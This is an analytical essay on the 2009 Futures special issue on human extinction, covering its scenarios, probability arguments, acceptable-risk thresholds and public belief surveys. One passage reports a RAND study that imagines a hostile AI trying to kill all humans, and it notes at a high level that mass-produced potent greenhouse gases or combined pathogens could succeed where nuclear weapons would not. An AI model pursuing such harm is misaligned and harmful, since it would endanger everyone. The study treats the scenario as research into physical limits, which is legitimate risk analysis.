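# The 2009 Futures special issue on human extinction

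## How the issue came about and what it contains

In December 2009, the journal *Futures* published a special issue on human extinction (volume 41, number 10), edited by Bruce Tonn and Donald MacGregor. It contains thirteen pieces and runs to about a hundred pages. Philosophers, astronomers and risk analysts had already been writing about the possibility of human extinction for decades. *Futures* is a journal of futures studies, the academic field that examines possible, probable and desirable futures. Much of the field's work consists of scenarios, which describe step by step how a future could come about and are not necessarily forecasts.

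Tonn worked in the political science department of the University of Tennessee in Knoxville, had ties to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, and had been publishing on the very distant future in *Futures* since 1999. The biographical note to a later article, Tonn and Tonn (2025), in *Medicine, Futures, and the Prevention of Human Extinction*, lists Tonn's degrees from Stanford, Harvard and Northwestern and role as president of Three3, a scientific and educational non-profit. MacGregor's name appears in the issue only beside Tonn's, on the introduction and one scenario.

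Planning began at least three years before publication. Peter Seidel (2019), in *Looking Ahead*, recalls being asked in 2006 to write a scenario of human extinction for the journal. Seidel, who was then about eighty and claims no specialist expertise, had "never given that any thought" but found the idea intriguing. That memory is slightly odd, since Seidel had edited an issue of another journal, *World Futures*, on "survival research" in 2003. Still, it suggests that the editors asked for scenarios that ended in extinction, at least in this case. For a later *Futures* issue on catastrophic threats, Baum and Tonn (2015), in *Introduction*, describe an open call for papers instead.

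### The thirteen pieces

The risk researcher Seth Baum (2011) lists twelve of the pieces in *Bibliography*, his compilation of general writing on global catastrophic risk. They make up about a tenth of its 115 entries. The only piece missing is Bainbridge's, which Tonn and Tonn cite. Elsevier, the publisher, keeps most of the papers behind a paywall, so an account of those can draw only on their titles and abstracts.

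The editors open with a short introduction, *Are we doomed?* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009), and later contribute a scenario, *A singular chain of events* (Tonn and MacGregor, 2009). Most of the other papers also describe ways humanity could end. Among the exceptions, *Human extinction scenario frameworks* (Lopes et al., 2009) discusses how to construct such scenarios, and *Beliefs about human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) reports a survey.

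| Author | Title | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| Tonn and MacGregor | *Are we doomed?* | Introduction |
| Carpenter and Bishop | *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events* | Past disasters |
| Morgan | *World on fire* | Two scenarios in which civilisation falls and humanity may follow |
| Coates | *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth* | Threats at three scales |
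| Tonn and MacGregor | *A singular chain of events* | A scenario that ends by the year 3000 |
| Carpenter and Bishop | *The seventh mass extinction* | Extinction with human causes |
| Jones | *Gaia bites back* | Accelerated warming |
| Lopes and colleagues | *Human extinction scenario frameworks* | Constructing scenarios |
| Bainbridge | *Demographic collapse* | Too few births |
| Goux-Baudiment | *Tomorrow will die* | The end of the human future |
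| Seidel | *Is it inevitable that evolution self-destruct?* | The scenario requested in 2006 |
| Bruce Tonn and Jenna Tonn | *A literary human extinction scenario* | Mary Shelley's novel *The Last Man* |
| Tonn | *Beliefs about human extinction* | A web survey of public belief |

### Extinction, catastrophe, collapse and existential risk

Several of these titles mention civilisation and humankind together, but the end of civilisation is not the same as the end of humankind. If a disaster killed 99 per cent of the world's eight billion people, about 80 million would remain, roughly the population of Germany. That would be a global catastrophe, an event that does great harm worldwide whether or not anyone survives it, but it would not be human extinction.

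It may or may not be a civilisational collapse, meaning that people survive but lose large-scale social order and technology. Civilisation carries on if the 80 million all live in one spared region with its power stations and farms intact, but probably not if they are scattered across every continent in groups of a few hundred.

It is harder to say whether the disaster realises an existential risk. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in *Existential Risks* (2002) for a threat that would either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The 99 per cent disaster therefore qualifies if the survivors never recover, and otherwise is what Bostrom calls an endurable risk. Nobody could tell on the day which it was. Bostrom uses a separate term, "crunch", for the case where human life continues but can never develop much further,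 and notes that a population reduced to stone-age conditions might or might not be hardier than other animals.

Even experts sometimes misuse the vocabulary. Tonn and Tonn warn that if worldwide fertility falls below replacement level and stays there, humanity will end in what Bostrom called "a whimper". Bostrom used the term for futures in which a posthuman civilisation arises and then gradually loses the things we value. He put the gradual loss of human fertility on a separate list of hazards that seemed too unlikely to include among the causes of sudden extinction.

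Tonn (2007), in *Futures sustainability*, uses "*Homo sapiens*" to cover any successor species, whether it evolves naturally or people engineer it. Tonn wants to preserve intelligence, so humans would count as having survived even if our descendants replaced us entirely and our own species were extinct in the strict sense.

### Why extinction mattered to Tonn

Tonn argues that life on Earth needs humans because they can practise foresight. The sun will one day make Earth uninhabitable, and everything alive here will die unless some of it has found a home outside the solar system. Tonn calls this escape "transcending oblivion". Finding a suitable planet would take at least several thousand years, possibly hundreds of thousands, and settling it would take thousands more. Bacteria and forests cannot plan such a move. The species alive at the great extinctions of 65 million and 250 million years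 ago could not foresee what was coming, and in Tonn's view life survived only by luck.

The three principles in the 2007 paper put the survival of Earth's life first and the survival of humans second, so Tonn's concern with extinction was ecological before it was humanitarian. Tonn (2002), in *Distant futures and the environment*, had already assumed that a catastrophic die-off of other species would drive humans extinct too. The third principle is to protect life's potential to leave Earth. It could be broken without extinction, in what Bostrom would call a crunch, if a small population lived in bliss on a green Earth but had burned all the concentrated fuel or lost its science.

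An obvious reply is that humans are destroying the very biosphere they are supposed to rescue, and that life would be better off if they died out soon and left room for something wiser. Tonn answers with a thought experiment. Human survival is the better bet for Earth's life if

P(humans avoid extinction) > P(intelligence re-evolves) × P(the new species avoids extinction)

"Avoid extinction" is shorthand on both sides: the species must last long enough to carry life away from Earth as well.

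Tonn supplies no figures, so the following are illustrative. If humans have a 10 per cent chance, re-evolution a 5 per cent chance and the new species a 90 per cent chance, the product of the last two is 4.5 per cent, and Earth's life would do better with humans. No successor, however capable, could reverse this result, because the product cannot exceed the 5 per cent chance of re-evolution. If humans instead have a 1 per cent chance, re-evolution 50 per cent and the new species 10 per cent, the product is 5 per cent, and Earth's life would do better without humans.

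Tonn objects that this gloomy result requires the newcomers to be far more likely to succeed than humans, and there is little reason to think they would be. They could just as easily do worse. If their chances only equal ours, the inequality holds for any probability of re-evolution below 1.

This is right, but how much better the newcomers must be depends on how likely they are to appear. If the chance of re-evolution is 50 per cent, they need only be twice as likely to succeed as we are. The argument therefore depends heavily on re-evolution being improbable, and it is weaker on this point. Tonn cites Stephen Jay Gould's view that intelligence was an unlikely accident, and doubts that it could arise again from bacteria in the time left, which is a few billion years at most and perhaps only several hundred million. But evolution would have to start again from bacteria only if most animals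 had died as well. Someone who wants humans gone for the planet's sake imagines a world that still has apes and crows, from which intelligence would need far less time to evolve.

The inequality also omits a point in Tonn's favour. It treats human survival now and the re-evolution of intelligence as alternatives, but humans could try to survive, fail in ten thousand years, and still leave a successor the chance to evolve. Ten thousand years is negligible compared with several hundred million. If that failure left the planet in the same state as an extinction today would, trying to survive would always be the better choice, because it would add an attempt without reducing the successor's chances. The case for early extinction therefore depends on humans ruining the biosphere or using up its resources before they die out, which many of the people Tonn is answering believe they will do.

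### How much risk is acceptable

A preference for survival does not determine how much risk of extinction is acceptable. Tonn addressed that question in issue 7 of the same volume, three months before the special issue. The abstract of *Obligations to future generations and acceptable risks of human extinction* (Tonn, 2009) puts the acceptable probability at or below 10⁻²⁰ (one in a hundred billion billion). Tonn derives this limit from three obligations that people alive today have to future generations: fairness, unfinished business and maintaining options.

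Fairness is most naturally read as a limit on what one generation may do to later ones. People alive today benefit from a dangerous technology or a cheap fuel, while people who had no say inherit the danger. The 2007 paper already contains a similar objection to economic policies that discount obligations to people just because they will live later. Maintaining options means, in Tonn and Tonn's words, leaving future generations free "to explore their own paths through time and space", and extinction would end that freedom entirely.

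Jonathan Knutzen's *Unfinished Business* (2023) names Tonn among a handful of writers who had hinted at the idea that extinction soon would be regrettable because humanity has important work left to do. Knutzen locates that work mainly in culture and knowledge, such as finding out whether there is intelligent life elsewhere. Feeding the hungry would not count, because it is a reason to treat people well if they exist, not a reason for there to be more of them. For Tonn, getting life off the planet is an obvious candidate. The view is attractive because it does not require anyone to think that adding happy people makes the world better. Many philosophers reject that assumption, and the usual argument from lost future welfare depends on it.

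The abstract gives the result without the arithmetic, but a simple calculation, which is not Tonn's, shows how such obligations can lead to a figure of this size. Regulators of pollutants often treat a one-in-a-million risk of death to an individual as negligible, which is an expected loss of a millionth of a life. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 100 million births a year, there would be 10¹⁴ future people. To keep the expected loss at a millionth of a life, the probability of extinction must be no more than 10⁻⁶ divided by 10¹⁴, or 10⁻²⁰. This limit depends on the assumed number of future people, and rises to 10⁻¹⁸ if humanity would otherwise last only ten thousand more years.

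A calculation like this fits fairness reasonably well, since it gives a future death the same weight as a present one. It is much less clear how the calculation could fit the idea of unfinished business, which does not count lives. Fourteen years later, Knutzen still found that idea "somewhat enigmatic" and undeveloped, so one should be wary of a threshold with twenty zeros that is based on it.

Natural risks alone appear to exceed the limit. Beckstead, Singer and Wage put the odds of an extinction-sized asteroid striking Earth this century at about one in a million, which is a hundred trillion times the limit. Perhaps most such impacts would leave survivors, but even if only one in a million killed everybody, the risk would still be a hundred million times the limit. No policy available now could reduce the risk that far, and a limit that every option violates doesn't help in choosing between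 them.

Oddly, Tonn seems to have thought in the same year that the risk of human extinction was within the acceptable limit. *Preventing the Next Mass Extinction* (Tonn, 2009) extends the framework to other species. According to its abstract, the standard for human extinction is one of only two that the world currently meets, "by chance, not by design". Either that paper uses a looser threshold, or Tonn then thought the actual risk was almost nil. The second reading has some support in the 2007 paper, where Tonn doubted that nuclear war or a pandemic could kill everyone by itself and worried instead about unlikely sequences of events. But that reading is hard to reconcile with *Human extinction risk and uncertainty*, where Tonn and Stiefel (2014) write that many people agree the risk is high and intolerable. They also ask what a society should do once it exceeds the limit, and describe six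 levels of action, from doing nothing to organising whole economies around survival, as in an extreme war. These levels are more useful than the threshold alone because they allow for degrees.

Nobody could check compliance with a limit of 10⁻²⁰ on extinction risk. The ordinary chance of a mistake in the analysis is many orders of magnitude larger than that, so a finding that the risk is below the limit means very little. Tonn and Stiefel (2013), in *Evaluating methods for estimating existential risks*, concluded that no existing estimate of extinction risk rested on a rigorous method suited to the purpose. One method they considered was to have people read extinction scenarios before giving a probability, so that they would be estimating something specific.

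## How the scenarios lead to extinction

Killing every human being is much harder than killing most of them. Goux-Baudiment (2009) puts this most bluntly in *Tomorrow will die*, arguing that almost no single event could do it, short of the planet suddenly bursting. People live on every continent and on remote islands, and they feed themselves in very different ways, so a disaster that kills everyone in one region usually spares somebody elsewhere. Tonn had reached much the same view by 2007. Several of the scenarios therefore rely on a series of harms in which earlier ones leave people less able to survive later ones.

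Carpenter and Bishop (2009), in *A review of previous mass extinctions and historic catastrophic events*, examine the suspected causes of prehistoric extinctions, along with past catastrophes and recent losses of species, to see what kinds of interwoven events human extinction would require. Later research supports the idea that some of the worst extinctions had several causes. ÓhÉigeartaigh (2025), in the review *Extinction of the human species*, describes the end of the Permian period as a cascade in which the planet warmed, the oceans turned acidic and lost oxygen, and methane escaped. The asteroid of 66 million years ago struck a world already under stress from enormous lava flows.

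The five great extinctions are a limited precedent for these scenarios. Some of the stresses behind them lasted thousands of years, and the lava flows lasted hundreds of thousands, while one of the 2009 scenarios takes seventy years. Each extinction removed more than 75 per cent of species, but the rest survived, and none of the species that died out had farms or granaries. Combined stresses are deadlier than single ones, but that doesn't mean a species as numerous and widespread as ours would die out.

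### Four chains of events

The scenario by Tonn and MacGregor has the simplest structure. In the first block, a group of events sharply reduces the population within a few years. In the second, the survivors lose their technology and their numbers fall further. In the third, global environmental events occur that the remaining people are unprepared to handle, and the last human dies of asphyxiation by the year 3000. The second block matters most, because people with sealed buildings and working machines might survive an environmental change that would kill them if they had only hand tools. The abstract gives no cause for the asphyxiation, but bad air could reach every island and valley, so geographic isolation would not protect survivors.

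In *The seventh mass extinction* (Carpenter and Bishop, 2009), the events leading to extinction span only the years from 2010 to about 2080. Global warming leads to famine, flooding and wars over resources. A new world order and worsening terrorism then lead to the release of a series of deadly engineered organisms. Finally, an impact causes earthquakes, tsunamis, more famine and eventually glaciation.

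Hunger and war could plausibly make terrorism more likely, but changing the climate does not make an asteroid impact more likely. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites odds of 1 in 120,000 for an impact by an asteroid more than a kilometre wide in the coming century, or about 1 in 170,000 over seventy years. If the scenario requires an asteroid of that size, its probability cannot exceed the probability of the impact, even if all the earlier events were certain. The earlier disasters can only make the impact deadlier, for example by leaving nobody able to deflect the asteroid.

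Goux-Baudiment accepts a stricter rule: the scenario may contain no radical break, and everything in it must have been known in 2009, at least in theory. Climate change and other existing trends combine over 150 years, and people make matters worse through apathy, inefficiency and political calculation. Goux-Baudiment admits that 150 years may seem too short for extinction, but adds that fifty years more or less would not affect the story's coherence. The rule makes the individual steps easier to believe. It also excludes any unfamiliar technology or physical process that might kill the people who would survive ordinary disasters.

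In *Is it inevitable that evolution self-destruct?*, Seidel (2009) argues that the human brain evolved for life in hunter-gatherer bands and copes badly with a complex civilisation. Organisations often act irrationally, and many of the people who run them lack the intelligence or integrity to use power well. In his scenario, the rich shield themselves from worsening conditions and mobilise only after a catastrophe strikes a wealthy country, when it is too late. Warming leaves only the far north and far south habitable, and the small populations there lose contact with each other. Within each population, aggressive individuals fight over what is left until no one survives.

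The scenario explains quite convincingly why people might fail to stop a slow disaster, but its ending is weaker. Fights usually leave a winner, and because the groups have lost contact, each would have to destroy itself separately. If there were twenty groups and each had a 90 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all twenty would is only about 12 per cent.

### Nuclear war and a hotter planet

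Other contributors build each scenario around one main process. In *World on fire*, Morgan (2009) describes two such scenarios, a fast "fire" of nuclear war and a slow one of runaway global warming. Nuclear war is a danger partly because "launch on warning" systems allow a country to fire its missiles before it has confirmed that an attack is under way.

Morgan takes the nuclear scenarios from Carol Moore, according to Samantha Pérez's (2021) Spanish summary of the paper. In one, a Russian warning system wrongly detects an American attack, Russia launches, and the United States retaliates. Each side is under pressure to use its weapons before it loses them, so Moore assumes that any exchange will escalate until most of the world's 20,000 warheads are gone. The slow fire depends on a positive feedback in which warming thaws frozen Arctic ground, the ground releases methane and carbon dioxide,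 and these gases cause more warming.

Morgan's subtitle mentions only the "possible" extinction of the human race. The caution is justified, because both scenarios are much more convincing as accounts of the end of civilisation than of the end of the species. For the slow fire, Morgan relies on a forecast by the scientist James Lovelock, who expected billions of deaths this century but thought that a few breeding pairs would survive in the Arctic. After a nuclear war, Morgan imagines that mutated, "subhuman" creatures might live on, and that the question of extinction would then hardly matter.

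Jones (2009), in *Gaia bites back*, goes further than Morgan on warming. Gaia is Lovelock's name for the Earth and its life considered as one self-regulating system. In Jones's scenario, human and planetary feedbacks take about 500 years to push that system into a new steady state, with a stable temperature below the boiling point of water but above what humans can tolerate. Human progress could continue up to the "bitter end".

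That last detail is odd because Tonn and MacGregor's survivors have already lost their technology, whereas the people in Jones's scenario may still have theirs and so have a better chance of building cooled shelters or finding a way to cool the planet. But the heat covers the whole Earth and does not go away, so people cannot flee to a better region or wait for conditions to improve.

### How probable is a long chain?

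A chain of events can look either absurd or alarming depending on one assumption. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that extinction requires five steps, each with a 10 per cent chance, and that none of them affects the others:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001, or 1 in 100,000

Now suppose that each step makes the next one likelier, so that the chance at every stage is 50 per cent:

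0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 ≈ 0.03, or about 3 per cent

The second result is about three thousand times the first. It is somewhat too high, because no earlier step makes the first step more likely. If the first step stays at 10 per cent and the other four rise to 50 per cent, the result is about 0.6 per cent, still over six hundred times the first result.

The case for chains therefore depends on how much more likely one disaster makes the next. Writing again in 2019, Seidel complained that people examine environmental problems one at a time, "as if looking through a tube", and miss how they worsen each other. That is often true, but disasters can also weaken each other. A population crash would reduce carbon emissions, and a first catastrophe might frighten the survivors into preparing for a second. For example, in the simulations in *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed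 Surface Ultraviolet Radiation* (2026), a regional nuclear war damages the ozone layer and causes more than 75,000 extra deaths from skin cancer over a century. A much larger war produces so much soot that it blocks the sunlight at first, and skin cancer deaths fall in the long run, which a scenario writer would probably not have predicted.

A chain of events can also seem more likely than it is. Suppose one group of people estimates how likely it is that an impact will finish off humanity by 2080. A second group estimates the likelihood of a longer story, in which famine leads to war, terrorists release engineered diseases, and an impact then finishes off the weakened survivors. The second group may well give the higher figure, because each event helps explain the next and the story is easy to picture. But the longer story is one of the ways the shorter one could come true, so it cannot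 be more probable. Psychologists call this mistake the conjunction fallacy.

A defender of the scenarios can reply that nobody needs to believe in any particular chain, because many different chains could end in extinction and their probabilities add up. A thousand separate chains, each with a chance of 1 in 100,000, would together give about 1 per cent. Pérez reports a similar argument in Morgan's paper, about false alarms and accidents during the Cold War. Each had only a small chance of starting a nuclear war, but the chances accumulate. With twenty incidents at 1 per cent each, the total is about 18 per cent.

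This is a good reply, and it works better for the beginning of a chain than for the end. There are many ways to start a nuclear war or wreck a civilisation. In most of the scenarios, however, all these routes lead to the same situation, in which a small number of scattered people are still alive and something has to kill them:

P(extinction) = P(only scattered survivors remain) × P(they all die, once that has happened)

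If the second probability is 1 per cent, the total cannot exceed 1 per cent, no matter how many routes lead to collapse. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly argues, about a different hazard, that a process that devastates the world's institutions still needs another mechanism to eliminate the survivors.

### Too few births

In *Demographic collapse*, Bainbridge (2009) argues that humans could die out in a thousand years without any disaster, by having too few children. Every country in the European Union already had a birth rate too low to sustain its population, and cultural globalisation could spread the pattern to everyone else. Bainbridge finds the possible social remedies unsatisfactory and suggests that humans may have to evolve into something else.

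Low fertility would take longer to cause extinction than one might expect. A population replaces itself at about 2.1 births per woman. If the world average fell to 1.5 and stayed there, each generation would be 1.5 ÷ 2.1, or about 71 per cent, of the size of the one before. A population of 8 billion would fall below one person after about 68 generations, or roughly 1,700 to 2,000 years at 25 to 30 years per generation. For extinction to occur by Bainbridge's date, the world average would have to be about 1.1 or 1.2.

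After twenty generations at 1.5 children per woman, there would still be nearly 10 million people. That is about the top of the range Seidel quotes from the US Census Bureau for the world population 10,000 years ago.

Swanson and Tayman (2025), in *Human Extinction*, reach a much earlier date by assuming that fertility keeps falling. The ratio of children under five to adults aged 15 to 44 dropped by 7.5 per cent between 2019 and 2024, and they assume it drops by another 7.5 per cent every five years. In their projection, the population falls to 2.8 billion in 2124 and 360 million in 2174, and the last people die by 2394. They also calculate that if births had stopped in 2024, extinction would come in 2134.

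Swanson and Tayman's projection is arithmetically correct, but it rests on an extreme assumption. After a century of such declines, the ratio would be about a fifth of its present level, or roughly half a child per woman worldwide, and it would still be falling. They dismiss a recovery as implausible, but past forecasters were similarly confident. According to Prospect's *Too few people?*, many people in the West expected imminent depopulation a couple of decades before the post-war baby boom. The demographer Wolfgang Lutz is more cautious. In *The Future of Human Reproduction* (2007), he finds that no existing theory can predict birth rates after a society has completed the shift from high to low mortality and fertility.

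An average also hides differences between families. Suppose that 99 per cent of people have 1.5 children per woman and 1 per cent have 3, and that children follow their parents' habits. The population would fall to about 1.7 billion after six or seven generations, when the two groups would be nearly equal in size, and then start to grow. Children often abandon their parents' habits, so this is not a forecast. But low fertility would cause extinction only if it persisted for many centuries in every community, including those that now most firmly reject small families.

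A shrinking population is more plausible as an early step in a series of events leading to extinction. Geruso and Spears (2023) warn that humanity could become too small to survive a threat that a larger population would survive. Bainbridge's opening condition, "if nothing else kills it first", allows for this.

### Could anything kill the last survivors?

Nuclear war could kill more people than any disaster in history, mainly through hunger. Smoke from burning cities would rise into the upper atmosphere and block sunlight for years, causing harvests to fail. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites one estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, and another team's finding that less soot would spread and the effects would be milder. Scientists still disagree. The National Academies' report *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) finds large gaps in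 the evidence about fires and about how people would respond, and finds that uncertainty accumulates along the whole causal path. Even under the higher estimate, up to 3 billion people would survive.

Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research institute, worked with an engineer and a mathematician to study whether anyone could deliberately kill all humans. They imagined a hostile AI as the attacker, but any attacker would face the same physical limits. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (2025), Vermeer explains that even detonating all 12,000 or so existing nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. There are too few weapons to irradiate all the world's farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that wiped out the dinosaurs. If a deliberate attack would probably fail to cause extinction, Morgan's accidental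 war is even less likely to cause it.

The evidence on warming is less settled. *Ecological Breakdown and Human Extinction* reports that six of sixteen known tipping elements, parts of the climate system that can pass a threshold and then keep changing by themselves, are likely to tip at 1.5 to 2°C of warming. These include coral reefs and the great ice sheets. Losing them would be terrible, but far less severe than the uninhabitable planet Jones describes. The model closest to Jones's scenario in ÓhÉigeartaigh's review has carbon dioxide reaching 1,300 parts per million, at which point certain cloud layers break up and the temperature rises by another 8°C. By a rough calculation, the world would then be 14 to 17°C above its pre-industrial temperature. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill consider the direct risk of extinction from climate change very low, while Kemp and colleagues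 call the worst cases "dangerously unexplored".

Vermeer thinks that people could survive ordinary warming, if necessary by moving to the poles. But the RAND team found that manufacturing a few hundred megatons of far more powerful greenhouse gases would make the whole planet too hot. Something like Jones's final state therefore seems physically possible, but reaching it this way would take a huge, deliberate industrial effort.

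The disease part of Carpenter and Bishop's scenario has aged best. ÓhÉigeartaigh knows of no credible account of how a natural pandemic could be the main cause of human extinction. But expert estimates of the risk from engineered organisms range from "extremely low" to Ord's 1 in 30 this century. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work on "mirror bacteria", whose molecules would have the opposite handedness to those of all known life, because such bacteria might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants.

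A single pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. The RAND team concluded that a combination of pathogens could probably come close to killing everyone it reached, and Carpenter and Bishop had also imagined a series of organisms. Isolation would still be an obstacle to extinction, because some communities would cut themselves off as soon as they understood the danger. *No Place to Hide?*, a study of regional resilience, identifies large islands such as New Zealand and Australia as good refuges because of their isolation, although they could quickly run short of fuel and medicine.

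Luisa Rodriguez, in an analysis on the Effective Altruism Forum, estimates that if civilisation collapsed and only scattered groups remained, extinction within about a generation would be more likely than not only if the number of survivors fell to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000. A few hundred people might be enough to repopulate the Earth. Rodriguez imagines 8 million survivors in 800 groups of 10,000, each with a 99 per cent chance of dying out. If their fates are independent, the chance that all of them die out is about 1 in 3,000. With 80 groups of 100,000 and the same odds for each, it rises to 45 per cent.

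Many independent events are unlikely to all happen, which makes long chains improbable but also protects scattered survivors. A drought or a feud in one valley doesn't affect people on another continent. A second catastrophe that was global would remove that protection. Rodriguez deliberately leaves second catastrophes out of the estimate, but Tonn and MacGregor's third block is a global one.

Natural shocks that severe seem to be rare. ÓhÉigeartaigh cites an estimate by Snyder-Beattie and colleagues that natural hazards have less than a 1 in 870,000 chance per year of causing human extinction, or less than about 1 in 870 over a thousand years. They derived it from how long the genus *Homo* has survived. Almost all the humans in that record had only simple tools, so it is a reasonable guide to the risk for people who have lost their technology, though an imperfect one because they would also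 lack their ancestors' skills. Rodriguez recalls the Franklin expedition, whose hundred or more members slowly died in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit had done for millennia. People who had lost their technology might also face damage left by industrial civilisation, such as unbreathable air, that has no precedent in the history of *Homo*.

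## The issue's methods and its survey of belief

### Comparing threats by deaths and dates

Each scenario follows one or two routes to extinction, whereas Coates (2009), in *Risks and threats to civilization, humankind, and the earth*, offers a framework for comparing many threats at once. It has three parts: a scale of devastation based on deaths, a time frame from now to the end of the Earth, and a set of questions for policy makers. Thirty years earlier, Coates and others wrote a report on the subject, *Risks to Humankind* (March 1979), for the Office of Technology Assessment, which then advised the US Congress on science and technology. Baum's bibliography, hosted by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, lists the report.

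The abstract does not give the steps of the scale, but a simple version would make each step ten times as deadly as the one below. The attacks of 11 September 2001, which Coates thinks were overhyped, killed nearly 3,000 people. The Black Death killed up to 200 million, according to *How Humanity Came to Contemplate Its Possible Extinction* (Moynihan, 2020), so it would be almost five steps higher. A nuclear war that killed 5 billion would be about one and a half steps above the Black Death, and killing all 8 billion people would be only a fifth of a step above that.

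A scale like this helps compare terrorism with larger catastrophes, but it doesn't distinguish extinction well from other catastrophes because they sit close together at the top. Counting survivors would work better, since the war leaves 3 billion and extinction leaves none. A death count also ignores the initial population. Moynihan notes that some evidence suggests *Homo sapiens* nearly went extinct around the time of the Toba supervolcanic eruption, about 75,000 years ago, though scientists disagree. Far fewer than 200 million people were alive then, so Toba would rank below the Black Death even if it came much closer to ending the species.

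The time frame matters because Coates thinks people neglect the timing of astrophysical catastrophes and the preparations for them. Over a century, nuclear war is a far greater worry than an asteroid. But if Beckstead, Singer and Wage's one-in-a-million chance of an extinction-sized asteroid per century held for 500 million years, we should expect about five such impacts, and the chance of at least one would be over 99 per cent. The brightening of the sun is also close to certain over the Earth's remaining life, but a government can safely leave that to its distant successors, whereas somebody has to look for asteroids before one arrives. Coates's policy questions presumably help to separate such cases.

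### Frameworks for writing scenarios

A scale shows how large a threat is. Lopes and colleagues work on how threats would kill people, and a machine-written summary of Tonn and MacGregor's introduction describes the Lopes framework as the first for writing extinction scenarios. The Lopes abstract states the purpose, to learn how to change before catastrophe strikes, but not the procedure. The following therefore describes the general method in futures studies, which may differ from the one Lopes and colleagues used.

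A scenario writer usually begins by listing the forces that could shape the outcome, such as climate, weapons and birth rates. The writer then picks the ones that are both important and uncertain, chooses a few distinct values for each, and combines them. Each combination is the outline of a story. Two uncertainties with two values each give four outlines, while five with three values each give 243, most of which the writer discards because they contradict themselves or resemble one another.

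Extinction scenarios could be sorted by whether the population falls quickly or slowly and whether the survivors keep their technology. Tonn and MacGregor's scenario combines a quick fall with lost technology. Bainbridge's combines a slow fall with intact technology, and Seidel's probably combines a slow fall with lost technology. None of the scenarios described earlier clearly combines a quick fall with intact technology, although a pandemic could produce that outcome.

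The main advantage of a framework over a single story is that it helps find gaps like that. Someone who writes one story tends to follow the most vivid path, and readers cannot tell which other paths the writer considered. A framework also makes scenarios easier to compare, because they differ in known ways. It does not make any of them more probable, and the scenarios will still omit any force that nobody lists. The Stanford Existential Risk Initiative's *Extinction Scenarios for 2075* later offered five scenarios as a starting point for discussing how risks cascade.

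### Who expects humans to become extinct?

For *Beliefs about human extinction*, Tonn surveyed almost 600 people online, and 45 per cent believed that humans will become extinct. Many of those thought it could happen within 500 to 1,000 years, others put it 5,000 or more years away, and very few thought it was close. *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026) mentions an earlier study, apparently Tonn's, in which only 3.1 per cent of participants gave a time frame of 100 years or less.

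*Public perceptions of future threats to humanity and different societal responses* (Randle and Eckersley, 2015) dates the special issue's survey to 2004, five years before the issue came out. *Cognitive representations of the future* (Tonn, Hemrick and Conrad, 2006) and *Thinking About the Future* (Tonn and Conrad, 2007) evidently draw on the same data. Between January and April 2004, 572 people from 24 countries completed the questionnaire, which asked them to answer yes or no to the question "Do you believe that humankind will become extinct?"

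Fifty-five per cent of respondents answered "no", which taken literally means that humanity will last for ever. That is hard to believe of any species, yet Tonn and Conrad were surprised that so many people had said yes. Some who said no may have meant only that they saw no end coming. Others may have expected divine intervention, or thought of distant descendants as human. The dates are also very rough guesses. On hearing the word "future", the median respondent thought of a point ten years away, and Tonn and colleagues found that people's ability to imagine the future went "dark" after about 15 to 20 years.

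To find out who tended to say yes, Tonn used logistic regression, a method that estimates how each of several characteristics changes the odds of a yes-or-no answer while the others stay the same:

ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = b₀ + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

Here p is the probability that a person says yes, each x is a characteristic such as age, and each b measures how strongly that characteristic matters. Suppose being secular doubles the odds of saying yes. A 40 per cent chance is the same as odds of 2 to 3. Doubling those odds gives 4 to 3, or a 57 per cent chance.

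Tonn found that secular people were more likely than Protestants to expect extinction. This expectation was also more common among older people, people who thought humans have little control over their future, and people who were more inclined to think about the future and better able to imagine it. Some of these effects can offset each other. For example, older respondents thought about the future less than younger ones did, so a simple comparison of age groups could partly hide the effect of age.

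The finding about imagination is doubtful. In the 2007 paper, people who expected extinction did think about the future more often, but they imagined it slightly *less* clearly, which Tonn and Conrad called somewhat paradoxical. The difference was only 0.08 points on a four-point scale and was not statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The two analyses may have used different measures or adjusted for different characteristics. Either way, the survey provides little evidence that a better imagination makes people expect extinction.

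### What an emailed survey can show

The researchers emailed the survey's web address to their main correspondents and to mailing lists, and asked recipients to pass it on. Anyone could answer. Three-quarters of the respondents were from the United States, 87 per cent were white, and almost 45 per cent had a postgraduate degree. Just over half were Christian and 27 per cent were secular or non-religious.

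The 572 people surveyed were not a random sample, so the 45 per cent figure has no margin of error. With a random sample of that size, the true figure would probably be within about four percentage points of 45 per cent. Tonn and Conrad accept that their percentages describe only the people who took part. They argue that the relationships between variables are more reliable, because a more representative sample would be unlikely to change them.

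That is too optimistic. If the secular respondents were mostly academics who already worked on the future, while the Protestants were mostly friends and relatives who had received a forwarded copy of the email, secular respondents would expect extinction more often even if religion made no difference. The survey does show that a fair number of educated internet users in 2004 expected extinction but thought it was centuries away, and it suggests relationships for other researchers to test.

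### Later surveys and their wording

Later surveys mostly have better samples but different questions. Jain's *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) describes the largest recent one, a poll of registered American voters by the magazine *The Argument*. UBC Psychology's *Apocalyptic beliefs are no longer fringe* (2026) reports on a survey in which Matthew Billet and other psychologists asked Americans about the end of the world. YouGov (2022) asked British adults when they thought humans would die out, which is closer to Tonn's question.

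| Survey | Respondents | What they judged | Time horizon | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonn | 572 people, mostly American, 2004 | Whether humankind will become extinct | None | 45% said yes |
| Randle and Eckersley | 2,073 people in four countries, 2013 | How likely humans are to be "wiped out" | 100 years | 24% put the chance at 50% or more |
| YouGov | 1,747 British adults, 2022 | When humans will become extinct | Open | 15% said within 500 years |
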